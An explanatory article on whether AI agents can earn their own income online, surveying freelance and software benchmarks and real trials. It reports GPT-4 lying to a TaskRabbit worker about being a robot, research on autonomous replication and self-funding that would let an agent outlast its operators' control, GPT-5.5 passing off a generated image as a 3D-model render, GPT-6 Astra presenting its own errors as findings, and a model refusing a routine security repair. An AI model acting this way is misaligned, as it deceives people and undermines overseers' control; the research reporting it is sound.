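# Whether autonomous AI agents can earn income from online work, and what limits them

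## What it means for an AI agent to earn its own income

An AI agent earns its own income ("autonomous earning") when a buyer pays for something the agent did, and no person found the work, did part of it or approved its steps. Companies and freelancers care about this because they want to know how much paid online work they can hand over to software. Researchers who study how people might lose control of AI care because if an AI can pay for its own computing, the people who run it can no longer stop it just by ceasing to pay.

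By the end of 2026, agents could do many kinds of work that people pay for, but they had earned very little on their own. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 trial with real money, made a loss.

### Models, agents, scaffolds and operators

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a web page or send an invoice. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The software around the model is called the scaffold. It consists of the model's tools, memory, instructions, checks and sub-agents (further runs of a model that take on part of the job).

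*Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes how the loop runs and calls the scaffold a "harness". The scaffold gathers the task, the latest observations and any saved notes, and passes them to the model. The model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. If the job is to repair a website, the model might write an instruction to run the site's tests. The scaffold runs them and sends the error message back to the model, which proposes a fix. The survey defines the agent as the model and the scaffold together, excluding the task, the files, the result and the checking of the result.

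An AI agent has an operator, the person or company that runs it and is responsible for its accounts and debts. Agents have no legal identity, so any bank account has to be in someone else's name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary case as "sponsor-bound", meaning that the operator supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by shutting down its process or revoking its credentials. An agent at the next level of the paper's scheme holds its own funds and covers its own running costs, but the paper acknowledges that there is little evidence of any agent doing this for long in realistic conditions.

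### From ability to income

Most tests of agents measure whether they can do a piece of work. Several more things have to go right before there is any money:

1. The agent does the work to a standard that somebody would pay for.
2. It has the use of an account on a marketplace, app store or payment service.
3. It finds a buyer, either by bidding for jobs or by drawing customers to something already on sale.
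4. The buyer, or a platform acting for the buyer, accepts the deliverable, meaning the finished file, code or report.
5. The payment arrives.
6. The payment exceeds what the agent spent to get it.

The order of the steps varies. A freelancer finds the client before doing the work, while an app maker builds the app without knowing whether anyone will buy it. In either case, a failure at any of the first five steps leaves no income, and a failure at the sixth means the agent makes sales but loses money. Suppose that an agent succeeds at each of the first five steps four times out of five, and that the steps are independent. It would then collect money on 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its attempts. Real steps are not independent, since one approved account can serve hundreds of jobs and one suspension can end them all. Still, the calculation helps explain why an agent can score high on the work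 itself and earn very little.

An agent called sami ran into several of these failures in a few weeks. It is one of six agents that *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) released onto the open internet, each with a budget that its running costs drew down. Its blog, samiopenlife, lists what went wrong. Zenn, a Japanese technology platform, suspended sami's account without giving a reason. Sami also bid for several jobs on NEAR Agent Market and lost every one, and it advertised itself on ClawGig but got no jobs. No client on any of these sites got as far as judging finished paid work.

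An agent's costs can also come from unexpected places. Qu and colleagues count five kinds: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. Expected revenue over a given period has to at least match their sum. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and succeeded. Development cost $25 in model usage, but the whole run cost about $1,000, roughly forty times as much. Repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review accounted for 97.5% of the total.

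### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Reports about agents and money make three different claims, often in the same breath, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **An agent did work for which someone once paid a person.** Suppose a bakery paid a designer $200 for a logo last year. A researcher gives the same brief to an agent, and a panel of designers finds the agent's logo just as good. The agent can do a $200 job, and nobody has paid it anything.
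- **A person earned money by using an agent.** Imagine a translator who takes on three times as many instruction manuals as before because an agent writes the first drafts. The translator still finds the clients, corrects the drafts and sends the invoices. The extra income is real, and it is the translator's.
- **An agent earned money by itself.** Imagine an agent that puts up a website offering to write picture descriptions for small museums, wins an order, does the work and collects $40. Its operator learns of the sale from the bank statement.

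Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are nearly always evidence only of an agent's ability to do the work. Where a benchmark's tasks have dollar values, those values are what a person charged, and they don't show whether a client would have picked the agent or paid it.

Telling a person's earnings from an agent's is harder, because the same sale can look like either. Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417* is about Felix, an agent that Eliason built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. In the interview, Felix introduces itself as an autonomous agent running a company, but the same page names Eliason as its operator. The total is revenue, before costs. According to the newsletter The Next New Thing, about $81,000 came from Felix's sales as a creator on a marketplace called Claw Mart, $76,000 from a guide and a set of agent "personas", $19,500 from the marketplace's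 own takings, and a few hundred dollars from another product. Eliason is building Claw Mart, so more than half of the revenue came through the operator's own marketplace. To count the sales as autonomous earning, one would have to know which customers Eliason brought in, which products Eliason worked on and which decisions Eliason approved.

A much smaller sum is a better example. Around its 79th day of running, sami collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. Masumori and colleagues had not assigned this task, and they call the sale the first income that any of their agents earned on its own. That seems right, although people had created the agents' accounts, repaired their failures and made software changes that the agents requested. None of the six agents earned enough to keep itself running, and from May the researchers paid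 them an allowance of $15 a day.

Many cases will fall between the translator and the museum website. Kapoor and colleagues report that their app-building agent needed only one avoidable intervention, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. They also warn that once people are allowed to intervene, it is hard to separate the agent's achievement from theirs, and that a headline can easily overstate the agent's independence. Checking who did each of the six steps is a practical way to address this.

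### Where the question came from

AI safety researchers took up the question of whether an AI could earn money as part of a larger worry that it might copy itself onto rented computers and keep itself running there. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for these abilities before its release. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code and delegate to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether such a program, with a cloud server, a little money and paid access to a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust, and in these preliminary experiments it could not.

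In a famous episode from those tests, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 said it wasn't. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), drawing on the fuller technical report, recounts that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring a worker, and that a researcher passed the messages along. People have often told the story as if the machine had hired a human on its own initiative.

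METR then set out the idea properly in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The paper defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do four things without help:

- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
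- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

METR deliberately left escaping from a developer's servers off the list, because it wanted a threshold that would still be useful if thieves had already taken the model's weights. In that case the model would not need to escape, and its ability to support itself would matter much more.

METR built four agents, each a model with a scaffold, and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. The tasks covered abilities that an AI would need to sustain itself, but even a perfect score would not have shown that an agent could make a living.

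Later tests kept this approach. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on its own replication tasks, such as loading an open-source language model onto a rented cloud machine. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a success rate of 0% over 100 trials, although the model completed some intermediate steps. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided replication into four abilities, including obtaining money or computing power. In AISI's *RepliBench*, the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. Models had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at getting past a simulated identity check. By the third quarter of 2025, AISI found the leading models better at obtaining computing power and money than at the later stages of replication, though it cautioned that it had tested them in controlled,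 simplified settings. All these models are now well behind the state of the art, so the results are useful mainly for showing that obtaining money was part of the definition of replication from the start, and that researchers tested parts of it separately and mostly in simulation.

A second line of thought came from business, where the AI entrepreneur Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed replacing Alan Turing's test of machine conversation with a commercial one. An AI would start with $100,000 and have a few months to make $1 million on a retail web platform. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Suleyman thought in July 2023 that something like this might be as little as two years away, which turned out to be too early. A person would still approve various points,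 open the bank account and sign the contracts, so an AI could pass the test without having earned the money autonomously.

### The main routes to income online

Leaving aside METR's example of cybercrime, people have tried three routes with a number of agents. The routes differ in which step is likely to be hardest.

In freelance work, a client posts a project on a marketplace such as Upwork, chooses among the bidders and pays for the deliverable. The demand already exists, but the agent needs an account, and it has to win the bid and satisfy the client. A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays for a valid report of a security flaw in its systems. Because the organisation has promised the reward in advance, the agent has little selling to do, and payment depends almost entirely on whether the report is correct and new. A small business, such as an online shop or a paid web service,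 starts with no buyers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September 2026 trial in which seven agents were each given $300 and a computer, and none took in any revenue.

There are other, more marginal routes to income. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week from the platform's payments to writers. They also list agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency. Trading profits could pay for computing, but the agent isn't delivering work to a buyer, so they fall outside autonomous earning as defined here.

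## How well agents do paid software work

Researchers have measured the work itself better than any other step towards an income, and software work best of all. In early 2025, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork for their paper *SWE-Lancer*. The jobs had real payouts totalling $1 million and ranged from $50 bug fixes to features worth $32,000.

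In some jobs the model had to write code, and in others it acted as a manager and chose between technical proposals. The researchers compared its choices with those of the engineering manager on the original job. They graded the code with end-to-end tests, which simulate a customer using the finished application, for instance by logging in, clicking a button and checking what appears. Experienced engineers verified each test three times.

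A model's "earnings" were the total price of the jobs it solved. A model that fixed a $50 bug but failed at a $1,000 feature earned $50. The best model at the time solved about 26% of the coding jobs and 45% of the management jobs, for a total of roughly $400,000. No one paid for the models' work, because the clients had already paid people to do these jobs.

Noever and McKee (2025), in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, used the same idea a few months later and got a very different result. They turned job advertisements from Freelancer.com into 1,115 small programming tasks, each with up to four automatic checks and a price that a statistical model had predicted from the job's skill tags. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model even then, "earned" $1.52 million of a possible total of about $1.6 million. But the paper also gives an average price of $306, which would make the 1,115 tasks worth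 only about $341,000. The dollar figures are therefore unreliable, though the model clearly solved most of the tasks.

The main reason for the difference is probably that the researchers rewrote the jobs. An advertisement headed "Data Entry - 2" might become a request for a Python script, with a sample input file and the expected output. If a client wanted a machine-learning algorithm inside a phone app, the task might include only the algorithm. The researchers had already worked out what the client wanted before the model saw the job, which is often a good part of a freelancer's work. Noever and McKee acknowledge that real projects involve ambiguity and context that their benchmark leaves out.

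### Measuring by time instead of money

The models in both of those tests are long out of date. The best-known measure of newer ones is METR's time horizon, which rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it, and the method goes like this:

1. METR assembles tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check. The original 170 took people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One short task was to pick out a file by its name (3 seconds), and a much longer one was to make a program that tests trading strategies run up to 30 times faster (8 hours).
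2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. An agent tries each task several times, and METR records each try as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length.
5. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the agent's time horizon.

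The curve in the fourth step has a simple form. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β is a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks that they complete.

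GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 paper, reached 110 minutes, and over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a faster doubling, about every 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take around an hour, and that an eight-hour task is a valuable piece of software work. So in under two years agents have gone from the smallest jobs anyone would buy to jobs of more than three working days.

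The 27-hour figure is less certain than it looks. METR built the new tasks because the old ones could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, but few people will take a test that lasts a week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Even in the previous set of 228 tasks, experts estimated 29% of the times, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

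In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The estimated rate of improvement is therefore more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model.

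METR's task times are useful for judging freelance work because the people it timed were new to the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and clients on Upwork are choosing among people like that. Being new to the code also makes their times longer. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the project well would need between one and a half and five and a half hours.

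### Five jobs in a row

A client who needs a particular job done has little use for an agent that completes only half of such jobs. Kwa and colleagues also found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly four and a half to seven hours.

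Suppose an agent new to a freelance marketplace takes on five unrelated jobs, each at the agent's 50% horizon. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. On average, two or three of the clients get something that doesn't work. Clients leave public ratings, and a new seller with that record will have trouble winning a sixth job at any price.

| Success rate per job | Five in a row | Twenty in a row |
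|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about one in a million |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 92% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent can improve its odds by taking smaller jobs. If it succeeds on 50% of 27-hour tasks and 80% of tasks a fifth as long, the formula gives it about a 94% chance of completing a one-hour job and about a 75% chance of completing five in a row. These estimates are probably too high, because the slope of the curve comes from early 2025 models and the test tasks are tidier than a client's.

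The agent could also choose jobs by type. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, where it succeeds about half the time, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The chance of completing five different jobs chosen at random is still 3%. But if five clients order the same thing, there is about a one-in-three chance that it is a task the agent always gets right. An agent that accepted only such tasks would rarely fail. The difficulty is identifying them in advance, and a pass rate doesn't measure that ability.

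### Small jobs for about a dollar

Agents can now do small, well-defined jobs reliably and cheaply. In September 2026, the project site for Ruby on Rails, a widely used toolkit for building websites, published *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a test of 17 models. Each model attempted 21 small tasks on a web application called Writebook, three times each, and was graded by tests it could not see. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs. Those 63 runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.19 each, and the median run took 5.4 minutes.

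GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 52 of 63 tasks for a total of $3.31, or about five cents a run. The lowest payment for a fix in SWE-Lancer was $50. At these prices, a seller could afford to run a job several times and compare the results, although the model is only one of the seller's costs.

The failures were again concentrated in a few tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so a single task accounts for three of its five failed runs. The previous version, Fable 5, had failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security tester's report. Kryukov and Petrov attribute this to the model mistaking a security task for a security problem. Fable 5.1 fixed every fault in the same report. A developer's safeguards could likewise cause a freelance agent to lose an ordinary repair job that it had the skill to do.

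Kryukov and Petrov also looked at how the agents solved the tasks. Rails has a built-in function suited to each task, but Fable 5.1 used it unprompted in only 26 of 63 runs, the best result so far. In eight runs it wrote its own substitute. Such code can pass every test and still leave the client's next developer with more to maintain, which is one reason a client might not accept it.

Two models are tied at 92%, so the test has little room left to measure improvement, and its makers are preparing larger tasks. Models have also continued to improve. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

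### Why coding suits agents so well

Software is close to the best case for an agent, partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. A program can test code thousands of times an hour without anyone reading it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

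The same feedback helps the agent on the job, because it can test its changes and fix failures repeatedly before a client sees the work. Logos and videos produce no error messages, which is partly why the mixed freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are a harder test. Code, error messages and documentation are also all text, which language models handle best. When METR applied its method to other fields in 2025, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

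In its November update, METR tested models on work that calls for judgement by asking them to design new evaluations for AI systems. Faisal reports that the METR staff who marked the results found none good enough to use, though the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these tasks come with complete instructions. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents, and says they are cleaner than real paid work. A client's brief is often a few lines long, and the freelancer finds out the rest by asking. The client may also change the specification halfway through, or turn out to have wanted something else. An agent that scores well on these tests has shown that it can build software from a complete description, but the tests hardly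 measure whether it would notice that a description was incomplete and ask about it.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they were improving just as fast on both, which counts against the idea that messiness will halt their progress.

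OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in their own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October the agents finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

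These rates are far below what you would expect from a 27-hour horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) takes this as proof that METR's chart misleads people about real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task length extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times what agents manage inside OpenAI and 41 times what they manage inside Google.

The gap is real, but part of it may arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows it, adjusting for METR's finding that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between two and seven. Predictions of an agent's income from its time horizon would still need a large discount. A freelancer is new to the client's code, so METR's hours are the better guide to how long a rival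 bidder would take. OpenAI's success rates are probably the better guide to how agents perform on tasks that nobody has tidied up first.

In November, Epoch AI tested six current models, including the two that lead its general index of ability, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

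## How well agents do other freelance projects

Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee in November 2026. That same month, it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of projects like those clients pay freelancers to do. This score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects where people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

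The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed the RLI with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Its projects include animation, architecture, product design, music and data analysis, so the test covers much of the freelance market that coding benchmarks leave out.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and excluded 21 that did not suit a standardised test. They advertised a job in each of the other 43 and recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 jobs each. The freelancers sold the researchers samples of their past work for an average of $41 a project. About 40 projects came from elsewhere, mostly from people whose work the researchers had found online. After discarding unsuitable projects, the researchers had 240 left in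 23 categories.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's deliverable. In one, the client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut stone. The freelancer gets a photograph and a table of measurements, and has to produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. In another, a tree-care company supplies a voice recording and wants a 60-second animated advertisement to go with it.

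The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. The means are much higher, at $632.60 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects cost over $10,000 or took more than 100 hours. Dividing the mean price by the mean time gives about $22 an hour. Together, the projects are worth $143,991. Freelancers reported the prices and hours themselves, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, considers the hours fairly realistic because they correlate well with the prices.

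An agent gets the brief and the files, works alone and submits its deliverable. At launch, it was instructed not to ask questions. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's version has small flaws, they forgive similar flaws in the agent's.

In the launch tests, graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time, because nearly everything would fail. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the grading was reliable. They re-examined every deliverable that the graders had passed, and they found no wrongly failed work in 50 random projects. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, because the mistakes will be harder to spot.

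The choice of projects affects how well the score measures an agent's ability to earn money. The researchers left out work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, work that requires a team, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. An agent might well do worse on these. But the researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, and that is probably where an agent could earn money most easily.

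The professionals' work is also a fairly demanding standard, because each deliverable is a finished job by someone good enough to sell their work, and freelancers presumably didn't choose their failures as samples. If 240 freelancers did these projects from scratch, some would also fail to meet the brief. An agent that matches the professional on 41% of projects may therefore be closer to the average bidder than it appears.

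### From six projects to 99

The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which makes them easier to picture.

| Reported | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
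| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The rise since launch is due partly to better models and partly to better scaffolds and bigger budgets for each project.

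Many articles give Fable 5 a score of 16.1% instead of 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the higher figure on 6 July. A few days later, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the figure came from an evaluation that US export controls had interrupted after 218 of the 240 projects. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects corresponds to 35 successes. The 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. If Fable 5 had failed all of them, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably ran the remaining projects and passed three of them.

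Scale AI's public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margin of error for these rates. If you treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, the margin on Fable 5.2's score is about six percentage points either way, much smaller than its lead over the other models in the table. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project, which is too few to show that either is better.

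Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra but leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have narrowed the gap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on the paper's own test of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law.

From October 2025 to November 2026, the best score doubled about every three months. That pace can't last, because one more doubling would take the score to 83% and the next to more than 100%. Hinchcliffe (2026) makes this point in *The Looming Labor Cliff* and warns against reading the score as the share of the world's jobs that AI could take. The score also isn't the share of freelance income that an agent could take, because projects differ so much in price. At launch, Manus completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, which was 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2%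 of the money.

### What went wrong and what went well

Mazeika and colleagues went through the graders' written reasons in roughly 400 of the launch evaluations and sorted the problems into four kinds. The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable could have more than one kind of problem.

- 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings made from basic shapes, or voice-overs that sounded robotic.
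- 35.7% were incomplete. One agent delivered a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.
- 17.6% had technical faults, such as empty or corrupt files or an unusable format.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, like a set of pictures in which the same house looked different from one view to the next.

A freelancer would catch many of these mistakes by opening the file before sending it. The agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking around a building, playing a game or clicking through a website. An agent gets no error message when its floor plan doesn't match the client's sketch.

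By July the work looked much better, and some of the remaining faults were harder to see. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's engagement ring far better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables the center chose as examples would have satisfied a client.

One client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a designer would make from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered that instead of a picture of the model. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and then found that the 3D model was useless.

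The successes at launch were mostly in sound, images and text. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to opening and closing music. They also did well on logos, advertising images, written reports and interactive charts. Many of these are small, well-defined jobs that people order online every day.

### Longer projects were not harder

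The length of a software task is a good guide to whether an agent can do it, and METR's time horizon depends on this. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the RLI, grouping projects by how long they had taken a professional, but the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours went up.

The projects come from many fields, and the tasks that take people a long time aren't always the ones that are hard for agents. A skilled musician can write down a tune by ear fairly quickly, but the models couldn't. They also couldn't play-test a game that runs in real time. But digital art or code that would take a person hours can take current models only minutes.

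Brand and Burnham looked at the ten published RLI projects and concluded that the long ones mostly involve many fiddly details. A freelancer spent 60 hours modelling a set of earbuds and animating five of their features, and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments took 30 hours. Much of that time goes into carrying out the work, which an agent can do quickly if it is capable of the task.

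The finding comes from models that completed at most 38 projects, too few when split into several groups to rule out a weak trend. The Center for AI Safety also says that the pattern may change as models improve. If the pattern holds, an agent can't protect its reputation by sticking to small jobs, as a coding agent can, and would have to choose by type of work instead. It could also take on some large projects, which account for most of the money, without much extra risk. The most expensive of the ten published projects, a set of interior design pictures for an apartment, took 22 hours, about a third as long as the earbuds project.

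### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work were less encouraging. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

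Epoch graded the results against a rubric, a list of what it would look for in an employee's work. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would be happy to hand a task over only if a model met all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

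They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items the models met may have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A report like this could be mostly correct and still mislead anyone who relied on its conclusion.

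In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

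The scores leave out one success. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing it made the test a little harder than a random sample of Epoch's work would be.

### How both results can be true

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the scoring. The RLI counts projects that pass, while Epoch's 65% counts parts of tasks that pass. If Epoch had scored its October test the way the RLI does, Fable 5.1 would have got zero out of 11. Bad luck might explain the gap between that and its 17.9% on the RLI. If each of Epoch's tasks had been as hard for the model as a typical RLI project, it would still have had about a one-in-nine chance of failing all 11.

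Fable 5.2 would have had only about a 0.3% chance of failing 11 such tasks, so the most likely reason for its poor result in the November test that Hong reported is that the work is different. A freelance brief for a $200 job contains nearly everything the agent needs. An Epoch employee has to know what Epoch has already published, which questions are worth asking and the house style, and nobody writes all of that down for each task.

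Brand and Burnham had described this limitation in February, when the scores were much lower. They compared the RLI with two other tests of work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Number of tasks | Mean human time | What the agent receives | Best score in February 2026 |
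|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 240 | 29 hours | Only the files it needs | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | Many files, most of them irrelevant | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | Only the files it needs | 74% |

In a typical GDPval task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment company and prepares a customer's quote from a spreadsheet of prices. Experts compare the result with a professional's version. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, which together make up the 74% in the table. In APEX-Agents, the agent might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The relevant documents are mixed in with files about another client and other countries' laws. An AI judge marks the answer against a rubric.

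The models did much better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long. The reasons probably include GDPval's tidier files, but also that APEX-Agents adjusted its tasks to be hard for AI and that the tests use different marking methods. The low RLI score in February was also partly because models were weaker at pictures, sound and 3D work than at text.

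GDPval has problems too. More than half of its tasks depend on research on the live web, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent that can look up what happened has an advantage over the professional it is compared with. Kan and colleagues also object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven and many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2.

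Newer results from a related test, GDPval-AA, don't establish how close models are to professionals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has an AI judge compare models' work, and the version that Brand and Burnham describe doesn't include professionals' work. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for that model on a later version. The rating is useful for ranking the model against other models but can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

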